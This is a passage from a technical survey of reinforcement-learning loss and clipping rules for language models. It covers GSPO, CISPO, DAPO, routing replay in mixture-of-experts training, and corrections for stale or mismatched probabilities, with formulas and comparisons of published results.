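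GSPO's published clip range did not work well in Meta's set-up, so Khatri and colleagues had to make it about ten times as wide. Upper limits of 1.004 and 1.005 gave similar results, with 1.005 slightly ahead, and even wider ranges performed about as well.

Meta plausibly needed a wider range because its sequence ratios probably varied more than Alibaba's. Some responses were up to eight updates old, and Khatri and colleagues divided by the generation software's probabilities, so the ratio also included engine mismatch. With the spread Mao and colleagues measured in their own runs, a limit of 0.004 would be about eight standard deviations away for a 4,000-token response, and GSPO would hardly ever drop such a response.

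Wider ranges than this also worked, which suggests that GSPO did not need to drop many responses. If it drops few, it gives nearly every token a weight within about 0.5% of 1. CISPO with a high cap keeps every token and also gives most of them a weight near 1. This similarity may be why the two rules had such close ceilings, even though their formulas look very different.

Another problem with GSPO was that several runs diverged partway through training, with a sudden drop in performance. Khatri and colleagues found no error in their code that would explain it. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter runs but not for those of a larger mixture-of-experts model.

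### Putting the DAPO loss back

The finished ScaleRL recipe combines CISPO with several other changes. It computes the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces engine mismatch. It leaves out prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong, and permanently drops prompts that the model solves at least 90% of the time. If a response gets too long, the software inserts an instruction to stop thinking and answer.

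Khatri and colleagues then undid one change at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings of all the versions, including the one that used the DAPO loss instead of CISPO, stayed within 0.02 of each other.

DAPO was slower, however. To compare speeds, Khatri and colleagues gave all versions the same average ceiling and refitted the curves, which gave $B=2.01$ for CISPO and $B=1.77$ for DAPO. If both curves had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the total gain. This estimate is rough because the midpoints can differ and Khatri and colleagues give no error margin for $B$. In their longest run, $B$ ranged from 1.56 to 1.70 depending on which part of the data they fitted.

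### How both results can hold

The most likely explanation is that CISPO and the 32-bit final layer solve much the same problem. In the earlier example of engine mismatch, the generation software gives the fourth token of the correct response a probability of 0.008 and the training software gives it 0.01, so its ratio is 1.25 before any update. With DAPO's upper bound of 1.26, the token loses its gradient once its probability in the training software passes 0.01008, a rise of less than 1%. Without the mismatch, it would keep its gradient until its probability passed 0.0126.

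CISPO gives the same token a weight of 1.25 instead of 1.00 and keeps training on it. In GSPO, a mismatch of this size in one token changes the ratio of a 4,000-token response by only about 0.00006. Token clipping is therefore the most sensitive of the three rules to small probability errors, because an error can change whether the model trains on a token.

Adding a 32-bit final layer to the basic recipe, which still used DAPO's clip range, raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, the same as the full recipe with CISPO. Removing it from the full recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Either CISPO or the 32-bit final layer seems to be enough, so a test that removes only one of them shows almost no loss.

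The other changes in the full recipe probably helped DAPO too. Fewer than 5% of responses hit the length limit during most of training, so the failure that cut short the basic recipe did not occur. DAPO also ran for more than three times as long as in the loss comparison, which makes its fitted ceiling much more reliable. The full-recipe result is therefore better evidence of how well DAPO can perform when the rest of the recipe works, though the loss comparison is better evidence of what happens when other parts of the recipe fail.

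Khatri and colleagues still recommend CISPO. They argue that a change that looks redundant in one training recipe can prevent failures in another, and that DAPO matches CISPO only after careful tuning. This is a good reason to prefer CISPO as a default, but it concerns reliability rather than the maximum performance a model can reach.

Other choices moved the ceiling of the full recipe much more than the loss did:

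| Change to the full recipe | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 0.610 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.645 |
| Response length raised from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 |

All these ceilings are for problems similar to those in the training data. Khatri and colleagues found that results on other benchmarks usually followed the same order, but runs with small batches stopped improving on those benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. Two rules with the same ceiling could therefore perform differently on new kinds of problems.

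### Similar peaks once training is stable

Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team came to a similar view in December 2025. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with one, two, four and eight updates per batch. Stable runs reached similar peak performance regardless of the number of updates, while runs that collapsed early peaked lower. They also trained three versions of a smaller model, each already fine-tuned on the outputs of a different model (from Alibaba, DeepSeek or OpenAI), and all three ended up performing about equally well.

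This evidence about clipping rules is indirect, because every run used token clipping or no clipping. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CISPO can make training unstable because it never drops a token, but they did not test it under that name. Meta's 100,000 GPU-hour run with CISPO remained stable, so the risk depends on the model and the rest of the training setup.

Final performance also depends on more than stability. In the team's own experiments, dividing by response length left training stable but lowered accuracy. A clipping rule could have the same effect if it removed tokens that the model needs to learn from. MiniMax claimed that this happened with words such as "Wait". In the full ScaleRL recipe, any such loss from DAPO's clipping was too small to detect in the performance ceiling.

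### Comparisons on other tasks

Outside ordinary mathematics, the results are mixed. *LongR* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long documents, found little difference between the three families. With the same training recipe, CISPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on LongBench v2 by 8.35 points and GSPO by 8.75. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.30 and 8.25. DAPO performed about as well and had the most even results across question types, so *LongR* used it by default. CISPO did best on medium-length documents and GSPO on hard questions, but differences between parts of a single benchmark can easily be due to chance.

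In a bargaining task, CISPO improved performance slightly more than GRPO for the buyer and by a wider margin for the seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained Qwen3-8B in each role, with the reward equal to its share of the possible gain from a deal. When tested under its training conditions, the buyer increased its share by 0.34 with GRPO and 0.37 with CISPO. Training the seller raised the average price by 0.35 of the possible gain with GRPO and 0.47 with CISPO. With CISPO, the average price exceeded the most that the product was worth to the buyer, so buyers lost money on average.

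On tasks where a model acts over many turns, the ranking was very different from Meta's. In *ARLArena*, GRPO had an average score of 46.16, compared with 34.03 for CISPO and 32.22 for SAPO. GSPO did best, with an average improvement of 13.3% over GRPO. CISPO and SAPO improved faster than the others at first, and their policies moved further from the starting model. We would expect both from rules that never fully stop a token's probability from rising. So CISPO's high ceiling in mathematics does not automatically carry over to other tasks, although a different cap or a smaller learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

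*TriCLE* (2026) also favours GSPO, this time for a vision-language model. GSPO reached a validation accuracy of 88.33% and took 2% less time to train than GRPO. But GRPO and DAPO had a KL penalty that GSPO lacked, and DAPO also penalised long answers, which conflicted with the prompt's instruction to reason in detail. Because of these differences, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of clipping.

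The least favourable result for CISPO comes from formal proofs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. They chose CISPO because of its results in the ScaleRL study and compared it with two simpler methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each. One trained only on correct proofs of theorems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts. The other was a form of expert iteration, in which a model learns from its own successful solutions. This method stopped sampling proofs of a theorem once the model had solved it 16 times.

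CISPO solved the fewest theorems because its entropy collapsed. When Bailey and colleagues added a second model that generated practice problems, the model trained with CISPO came to solve most problems either every time or never, and such problems provide no training signal to a group-based method. The practice problems left CISPO's final solve rate essentially unchanged but helped the method that trained only on correct proofs.

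This result doesn't show that token clipping would have done better, because neither of the simpler methods uses it. They also differ from CISPO in which problems they train on and in how they treat wrong answers. Part of the conflict with Meta's result may come from what the two studies measured. Khatri and colleagues measured how often the model's answers were correct, which can improve even as the answers become more alike. Bailey and colleagues counted every theorem the model solved at least once during training, and a model that keeps writing the same proof is unlikely to solve new theorems.

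## Which rules keep mixture-of-experts training stable?

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are harder to train stably than dense models because a small change in their parameters can send a token through different experts and abruptly change its probability. GSPO changes the ratio rule so that a jump in one token's probability matters less. Routing replay holds the choice of experts fixed during training, without changing the ratio rule. Alibaba's Qwen team has published evidence for both methods, and other groups have since tested them with mixed results.

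### Why a small update can move a ratio a long way

In each MoE layer, the router gives every expert a score and keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. If $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $z_e$ the score of expert $e$ and $E_e(h)$ its output for the input $h$, the layer computes

$$o=\sum_{e\in S}g_e\,E_e(h),\qquad g_e=\frac{\exp(z_e)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(z_j)}$$

The weights $g_e$ change smoothly with the parameters, but the set $S$ changes in jumps. If the experts ranked eighth and ninth have nearly equal scores, a tiny parameter change can swap them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 MoE layers and sends each token through 8 of the 128 experts in every layer, for a total of 384 expert choices per token. While developing GSPO, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the activated experts changed with each update, or about 38 of the 384.

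A swapped expert was the lowest-ranked of the eight, so it supplied at most one eighth of the weight in its layer. But many swaps occur per token, and each changes the input to all later layers.

We can separate the effect of the parameters from the effect of the routing. If $e_{\text{old}}$ are the experts that the old policy used for a token and $e_\theta$ those that the current policy uses, the importance ratio is

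$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid e_\theta)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid e_{\text{old}})}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid e_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid e_{\text{old}})}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid e_\theta)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid e_{\text{old}})}$$

Suppose one update raises the probability of the running example's fourth token from 0.010 to 0.011 with the old experts, but to 0.013 with the new ones. The ratio is 1.30, the product of 1.10 from the parameter change and 1.18 from the routing change. Token clipping removes the token's gradient in the correct response, although the parameter change alone would have kept the ratio inside the clipping range. In a wrong response, the same jump would increase the token's weight, and token clipping does not limit that increase.

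Routing can also differ when the parameters are identical, because the inference and training software compute slightly different scores. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) measured this by generating answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and passing them through the training software. About 10% of the routers picked a different set of experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between inference and training was about 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose inference and training probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

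### GSPO's test without routing replay

The Qwen team had previously relied on routing replay to train MoE models with GRPO, which did not converge properly without it. GSPO was meant to make replay unnecessary. To test this, Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO with replay against GSPO without it on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They used four mini-batches per batch and their usual clip ranges (0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO and 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO).

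GSPO trained stably throughout. With the same compute and number of prompts, it reached a higher training reward and scored better on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and Codeforces (a rating from programming contests). Zheng and colleagues conclude that GSPO "fundamentally resolves" the problem of changing experts. They also point out that replay uses extra memory and communication and may limit what the model can learn.

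"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that an MoE model remains a good language model when its routing changes, so the probability of a whole response stays fairly steady even if the probabilities of individual tokens change sharply. If the routing noise is independent between tokens, averaging over a 4,000-token response reduces it by a factor of about 63. But GSPO's upper clipping limit is also 675 times closer to 1 than GRPO's, so the noise is larger relative to the clipping range and affects GSPO's clipping decisions more than GRPO's.

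GSPO's stability more likely comes from its nearly equal weights. Routing noise can make GSPO drop a response, but it can hardly give a single token a weight of 8 or 40. This is consistent with a preliminary result from Yao and colleagues, who found that GSPO learned about equally well on the same model when they didn't use the sequence ratio as a weight.

The comparison shows that GSPO can train an MoE model without replay. However, Zheng and colleagues did not report results for GSPO with replay, so we can't tell whether adding it would have improved GSPO further. GSPO also doesn't make routing any more stable, an objection Zhang and colleagues raise in their work on MoE training.

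### Where GSPO became unstable

Practical experience with GSPO varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning of language models, recommends it for a 30-billion-parameter MoE model because the model's token ratios "explode". It also credits GSPO's sequence ratio with fixing a run that had seemed to be making no progress.

In their large comparison of training recipes, Meta's researchers had GSPO runs diverge with both a dense model and Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. Restarting from a stable checkpoint worked for the dense model but not for Scout.

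Routing cannot be the only cause of the divergence, because the dense model diverged too. If the Scout runs also used Meta's wider clip range, GSPO probably dropped very few responses, so those runs do not show how GSPO behaves with a narrow range.

In later work from the Qwen team, Gao and colleagues tested SAPO on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four updates per batch, nearly the same set-up as in the GSPO paper, and their GSPO baseline collapsed early. GSPO clearly reduces the harm from routing changes, but the original claim that it "resolves" the problem is too strong.

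### Two kinds of routing replay

Training on a response involves three passes through the model. The inference software generates the response, the training software computes its probabilities under the old policy, and the training software computes them again for each update. In an MoE model, the routers can choose different experts in each pass. The two kinds of replay differ in which choices they record and where they reuse them:

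| Method | Generation | Scoring under the old policy | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | Own choice | Own choice | Own choice |
| R2 (vanilla routing replay) | Own choice | Own choice | Experts from scoring |
| R3 (rollout routing replay) | Own choice | Experts from generation | Experts from generation |

R2 is the version the Qwen team used with GRPO. It removes the routing factor from the ratio above, so the fourth token's ratio would be 1.10 instead of 1.30. R3, which Ma and colleagues introduced, does the same and also makes the two engines use the same experts. Both methods hold only the set $S$ fixed. The training software still computes the weights $g_e$ from the current scores, so the router continues to learn.

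In Ma and colleagues' measurements, R3 halved the KL divergence between the engines to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value. It also made tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the engines about ten times rarer. R3 can help even when each batch gets only one update, because it corrects for engine mismatch. R2 has no effect in that case because the current and old policies are identical.

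Ma and colleagues tested this case on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO peaked at 62.2% and collapsed at step 60, when the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With R3, it reached 71.8% and had not collapsed when training ended at step 180. R3 also prevented a collapse on software engineering tasks, where the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.8% to 38.6%.

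How much time R3 adds depends on the implementation. Ma and colleagues measured about 3% more time per token. *Relax* (2026) reports that R3 made each step 32% slower in the open-source library verl but only 1.9% slower in the new training system it presents. In that test, R3 reduced the mismatch by about 38% but left the reward curve unchanged, so a smaller mismatch does not always lead to better training.

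### The bias that replay adds

Replay trains the model with one set of experts, but the deployed model uses another. Zheng and colleagues (December 2025) describe this as a change in the target policy. R3 changes the target policy in every mini-batch. R2 leaves it unchanged in the first mini-batch of each batch, because the parameters have not changed since scoring.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, work out what happens to the gradient. With the set $S$ fixed, the layer's output depends on the score of expert $j$ as follows:

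$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}g_j\,\big(E_j(h)-o\big) & \text{if } j\in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The router therefore learns about an expert only from tokens that pass through that expert, and the expert's own parameters are trained only on those tokens. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token. Under the old policy, experts A, B and C scored 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, so the layer used A and B. The scores are now 2.00, 1.00 and 1.02, so the current router would use A and C and give C about 27% of the weight. Under replay, the token still goes through A and B, so C gets no direct gradient from it.

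Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage, since C took no part in generating the token and training C on it would add noise. But the policy gradient requires the derivative of the current policy's probability, and the current policy uses C. Jin and colleagues are therefore right that replay introduces a bias. Their proof shows that the bias can be nonzero, but not that it is large. C can also still learn from other tokens.

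Their experiments suggest that replay isn't always the best remedy. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO and compared R3 with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which corrects for the difference between the engines with a weight capped at 2. The table shows the best accuracy on AIME 2025. The last column shows the results for TIS combined with their own method.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | With R3 | With TIS | With TIS and Router Drift Control |
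|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 48.7 | 62.9 | 67.2 |

R3 also scored lower than TIS on the other three benchmarks at every number of updates. In Ma and colleagues' earlier experiments with one update per batch, however, R3 beat TIS by 5.6 points on the fine-tuned model and by 1.5 on the base model. Numerical precision may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues generated responses in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit, while Ma and colleagues generated responses in 16-bit. R3 makes training use the same experts as generation, but it doesn't correct the other errors from low precision, which TIS partly does.

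Router Drift Control drops the responses whose routing changed most between generation and training, 8% of them by default. It measures the change by comparing how often a response used each expert in each layer during the two phases. Training on the remaining responses uses the current router's choices, which avoids the bias of replay. The measure can miss changes that cancel out, such as two tokens in a response exchanging experts, because the counts stay the same.

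### Does token clipping still matter with replay?

In their December 2025 experiments, Zheng and colleagues tested clipping and replay together. They used MiniRL, which masks the tokens that token clipping would drop, and kept the model and 8-bit inference from their test of length normalisation. They increased the batch size from 1,024 responses to 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192, which gave two, four or eight updates per batch.

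With two and four updates, training collapsed early and reached a lower peak accuracy if either clipping or replay was missing. Fixing the routing was not enough on its own, because ordinary parameter changes could still move the policy too far from the old one.

Which kind of replay worked better depended on how often the trainer reused the data. R2 did better than R3 with two updates per batch, but with four and eight it could not keep training stable, and R3 did better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that when data are fresh, the bias that R3 adds to the first mini-batch outweighs its benefits. With more updates, the first mini-batch is a smaller share of the total and keeping the ratios steady matters more.

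Zheng and colleagues found that, with one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve accuracy. It also failed to prevent the rapid collapse that followed when they removed the importance weight for mismatch. These results conflict with the large gains from R3 that Ma and colleagues reported. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Ma and colleagues used shorter runs, of at most 180 steps, and more precise inference.

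These runs show that a token-level rule needed both replay and clipping in this demanding set-up. None of them used GSPO, so they do not show that a sequence ratio also needs replay.

### What this means for CISPO

From these results, Zheng and colleagues warn that CISPO can be unstable because it never drops a token. The MiniRL runs without clipping worked much like CISPO, with a cap of 5. The main difference is that CISPO also divides by the number of tokens in the group. These runs collapsed with two and four updates per batch, even with R2.

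Developers have trained large MoE models with CISPO. MiniMax used it for the 456-billion-parameter M1, with 16 rounds of updates per batch. Meta trained Scout with its finished recipe, which uses CISPO without routing replay. That run was stable, and fewer than 2% of responses reached the length limit. GSPO had failed on the same model, though probably with a different recipe.

A smaller engine mismatch could explain why these runs succeeded. Both MiniMax and Meta computed the final layer with 32-bit numbers to bring the two engines' probabilities closer together, whereas the Qwen team chose a large mismatch as a stress test. If this explanation is right, CISPO can work on MoE models when the probabilities are accurate but tolerates little error in them. Testing this explanation would require CISPO runs that differ only in precision. A developer whose CISPO run becomes unstable can add MiniMax's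 optional mask, which makes the method almost identical to MiniRL.

### Weighting by the change in routing

Router-Shift Policy Optimization (RSPO) uses the change in routing to adjust the ratio and lets the router choose freely. Zhang and colleagues take the experts that a token used under the old policy and measure how much their routing probabilities $p$ have changed, averaged over $N$ layers and $K$ experts per layer:

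$$\gamma_t=\max\Big(\gamma_{\min},\ \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\log p_{l,k}-\log p_{l,k}^{\text{old}}\big|\Big)\Big)$$

$\gamma_t$ is 1 if the routing has not changed, about 0.90 if the average change in the logarithms is 0.1, and about 0.50 if it is 0.7. RSPO multiplies each clipped token ratio by $\gamma_t$ and then takes the geometric mean over the response, as GMPO does. A stop-gradient keeps $\gamma_t$ constant. When Zhang and colleagues let the gradient pass through $\gamma_t$, a small test model collapsed after about 40 steps.

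The paper describes the factor $\gamma_t$ as reducing the influence of tokens whose routing has drifted, but in the published formula it changes the weight of the whole response, because all unclipped tokens in a geometric mean share one weight. The formula also divides by $\gamma_t$ when the response is bad, so if every token had a $\gamma_t$ of 0.9, a good response would count 10% less and a bad one 11% more. The code in the paper seems to multiply by $\gamma_t$ in both cases, so the tested version may not give bad responses this extra weight.

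The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 40,000 mathematics problems with two updates per batch. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2 |
| GRPO | 71.5 |
| GSPO | 76.4 |
| GMPO | 76.4 |
| RSPO | 77.1 |

GRPO's accuracy fell sharply between steps 200 and 500 and only partly recovered, finishing below the untrained model's. GSPO and GMPO remained stable without any routing fix. Because both use the geometric mean, their stability suggests that it matters more than whether the rule clips tokens or responses. RSPO's further gain of 0.7 points is too small to show that $\gamma_t$ helps. Its largest lead over GMPO was 2.5 points on AMC 2023, or about two of the 83 problems.

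Zhang and colleagues also tried three simpler routing fixes on a small model with 385 million parameters: freezing the router, copying the old router's scores and reusing the old choice of experts. None made training satisfactorily stable. However, that model sends each token through only one expert per layer, so changing the expert replaces the layer's whole expert output instead of at most an eighth. The result is therefore weak evidence against replay in larger models.

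### Predicting the next routes

Replay becomes less accurate as the router learns, because the recorded experts increasingly differ from those that the current router would choose. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR²*, try to record better ones. Predictive Routing Replay (PR²) adds a small linear predictor to each router, which adjusts the scores before the layer chooses its experts:

$$\hat\rho=\mathrm{softmax}\big(hW_{\text{old}}+hW_p\big)$$

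Here $h$ is the layer's input, $W_{\text{old}}$ contains the old router's parameters and $W_p$ contains the predictor's. The trainer records the experts with the highest adjusted scores and reuses them in every update on that batch. From the second update on, it also trains $W_p$ to reduce the KL divergence between the current router's probabilities and the prediction. This teaches the predictor how the router usually changes over the next few updates, which it applies to the following batch.

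On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the extra calculation while recording the routes was about 0.7% of the active experts' computation. Dong and colleagues trained this model on mathematics problems and reported average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and HMMT 2025. All columns except GSPO use GRPO's ratio rule.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | R2 | R3 | PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
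| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 41.9 |

PR² had the highest average in every row. The R3 figures come from a separate comparison, averaged over three seeds, in which adding prediction to R3 raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.3 points. PR² led R2 by 8 to 13 points, but the smaller gains over R3 are probably a better estimate of the benefit of prediction.

The routing data also raise doubts about the larger gains. At the end of training with two updates per batch, the recorded and current experts matched completely in 76.9% of cases for GRPO, 88.8% for R2 and 91.5% for PR². The 2.7-point difference in matching between PR² and R2 seems small for a gain of 9.2 points in accuracy, and the experiments do not show whether matching accounts for all of that gain.

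PR²'s advantage over R2 was smaller on other models. It was 1.2 to 3.4 points on Moonlight-16B-A3B and at most 0.8 points on the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B, where plain GRPO did slightly better than R2 with two updates per batch.

Dong and colleagues' results also conflict with the Qwen team's advice to use R2 when data are fairly fresh, because R3 was already 4.6 points better with two updates per batch. Dong and colleagues used batches of 512 responses instead of 2,048 and started from a base model without fine-tuning. The number of updates is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing between R2 and R3.

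### The ratio rule against the routing fix

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they trained the same model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, with both ratio rules, each with and without R3. They used eight updates per batch. The table shows the model's best average accuracy on the four mathematics benchmarks for each combination.

| Ratio rule | Without replay | With R3 |
|---|---|---|
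| GRPO | 48.8 (collapsed at step 120) | 68.1 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | 69.0 |

Changing only the ratio rule, from GRPO's to GSPO's, added 17.9 points, and changing only the routing, with R3, added 19.2. Both changes together added 20.2, far less than the sum of the separate gains. GSPO and R3 therefore seem to solve largely the same problem, and either one prevented the collapse. When R3 kept the experts matched, GSPO's lead over GRPO shrank to about one point, which could be chance.

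Dong and colleagues' results favour the routing fix more strongly. GRPO with R3 beat GSPO by 4.6 to 6.4 points, while GRPO with R2 sometimes beat GSPO and sometimes did worse. Their GSPO runs included a KL penalty that the GRPO runs lacked, so the ratio rule may not account for the whole difference.

The ratio rule can explain much of GSPO's stability in runs without replay, but a token-level rule can achieve similar stability if the experts match and the trainer still clips. Matching experts are not enough when the engine mismatch is large, since R3 collapsed without an importance weight. It is less certain how long GSPO remains stable without replay, because Ma and colleagues stopped at step 180, too early to rule out the kind of late divergence that Meta saw.

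## Which rules cope with stale data?

Stale responses cause much the same problem as changed routing, because the current policy no longer gives a token the probability it had at generation. *BAPO* (2025) reports that as the data get older, GRPO clips more tokens, loses entropy faster and becomes less stable. GSPO replaces token ratios with a sequence ratio, but this does not remove the problem. When *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 on Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy fell for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO.

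### Two gaps in one ratio

Many asynchronous systems use the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu_{\theta'}$, where $\pi$ is the training software's probability, $\mu$ is the inference software's reported probability, $\theta$ are the current parameters and $\theta'$ are the parameters that generated the response. This ratio is the product of engine mismatch, $\pi_{\theta'}/\mu_{\theta'}$, and staleness, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta'}$. In the earlier example, the fourth token of the correct response had $\mu_{\theta'}=0.008$, $\pi_{\theta'}=0.01$ and $\pi_\theta=0.03$, so its ratio was $1.25\times3.00=3.75$.

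*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) compared the two engines' probabilities for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with identical parameters. The ratios fluctuated widely for rare tokens, while the absolute differences in probability were much steadier. An error of 0.002 changes a probability of 0.008 by 25% but a probability of 0.8 by 0.25%, so a rule based only on ratios can treat numerical noise in a rare token as a real change in the policy.

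According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the size of the mismatch also depends on the current parameter values, and smaller updates suppress it. Li and Liu (2025) separate the resulting damage into bias, which pushes the optimiser towards the wrong solution, and variance, which can halt its progress. Most remedies reduce one but increase the other.

### Clipping around a more recent policy

In ordinary PPO, the old policy has two functions. It supplies the denominator of the importance ratio, and it is the centre of the clip range. Decoupled PPO, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman proposed in 2022, uses a different policy for each. AReaL, an asynchronous training system from 2025, adopted the idea for language models. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, give the objective in this form:

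$$L_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(r'_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r'_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad r'_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

The proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is a recent snapshot of the model. The first factor corrects for changes in the model between sampling and the snapshot, and the clip limits only the changes since the snapshot.

Suppose the snapshot gives the fourth token of the correct response a probability of 0.027. The first factor is then 3.375 and $r'_t$ is about 1.11, which is inside the clip range, so the token is kept with a total weight of 3.75. Clipping around the inference software's probability would have dropped the token once its probability rose above 0.0096.

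Decoupled PPO therefore loses far fewer tokens from old responses. Inside the range, its weight is the full token ratio, which still ignores the ratios of the other tokens in the response. Its main weakness is high variance, because the first factor has no cap. The clip range also moves with each new snapshot. If a token's probability rises by 20% from each snapshot to the next, it will more than quadruple after eight snapshots without leaving the range.

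Qi and colleagues consider a moving centre dangerous. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on the training set. One of their algorithms did this when they measured movement from the inference software's probabilities. When they measured it from the probabilities that the training software recomputed for the same parameters, mismatch grew and performance collapsed. The Qwen team's MiniRL, which also clips around the recomputed policy, collapsed too. Such clipping limits the staleness factor but not the mismatch factor. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training computation by about 25%.

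In Bai and colleagues' tests on interactive tasks, decoupled PPO did better than any other method whose trust region is not centred on the policy that generated the data. Qi and colleagues' conclusion that the trust region must be centred on that policy is therefore too strong as a general rule.

### Cap the weight, drop the token or reject the response

Truncated importance sampling leaves PPO's clip alone and caps the correction for mismatch. Feng Yao and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2025. The clipped term for each token gets the extra weight

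$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\theta'}}{\mu_{\theta'}},\ C\Big)$$

With a cap of $C=2$, the fourth token's mismatch ratio of 1.25 stays unchanged. If the inference software had given the token a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.008, the ratio would be 5 and the cap would reduce it to 2. Such tokens count too little, however large the batch, which is the same bias as in CISPO.

Truncation helped GRPO considerably in Jin and colleagues' experiments on a mixture-of-experts model, but in Qi and colleagues' test it made training collapse sooner, both for MiniRL and for a plain policy gradient with token ratios. Qi and colleagues suspect that truncation mostly affects rare tokens, whose ratios are the noisiest, and so weakens the signal from tokens the model needs for exploration.

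IcePop, another method from 2025, drops a token if its correction is outside a set interval. Unlike PPO's clip, this mask does not depend on the sign of the advantage. The assumption is that a token has no usable gradient if the training and inference engines give it such different probabilities. Dropping these tokens introduces more bias than capping their corrections, but it keeps outliers with doubtful weights out of the update.

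Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, accept or reject each response as a whole. According to Bai and colleagues, this method, called sequence-level masked importance sampling, multiplies the token ratios and rejects the response if the product exceeds a threshold. It weights every token in an accepted response by the full product, so it accounts for the other tokens' ratios, which the token-level objective leaves out. However, it discards entire responses.

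The table applies each rule to the full ratio, including mismatch. The fourth token has a ratio of 3.75 in the correct response and 10.00 in the wrong one, where its probability has risen from 0.008 to 0.08. For decoupled PPO, the snapshot is close enough to the current policy that the clip is inactive.

| Rule | Correct response, tokens 1 to 4 | Wrong response, tokens 1 to 4 | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
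| Token clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 0 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 10.00 | Loses tokens that have moved with their advantage |
| Decoupled PPO | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 3.75 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 10.00 | Loses tokens that have moved since the snapshot |
| Cap of 2 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 2.00 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 2.00 | Undercounts tokens that have become more probable |
| Token mask, 0.5 to 2 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 0 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.95, 0 | Loses all outliers |
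| Response mask, 0.1 to 10 | 3.74 for all | 9.98 for all | Loses responses, especially long ones |

The wrong response barely passes the response mask, so all four of its tokens get a weight of almost 10. With slightly more drift, all four weights would have been 0.

A limit on the full product also rejects long responses more often than short ones. With the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, an interval of 0.1 to 10 would reject about 2% of responses at 1,000 tokens, 23% at 4,000 and 45% at 10,000. Staler data would raise all three figures. The training library verl has since added a version of the mask that uses the geometric mean, as GSPO does, and is therefore biased against short responses instead.

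A milder version rejects only bad responses. *Training Inference Mismatch*, a documentation page for the SWIFT training framework, describes a mask, off by default, that drops a response if its advantage is negative and its measured gap from the old policy exceeds a threshold. The mask keeps every correct response, however old, on the assumption that penalizing stale text does more harm than rewarding it.

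### A limit on the batch as a whole

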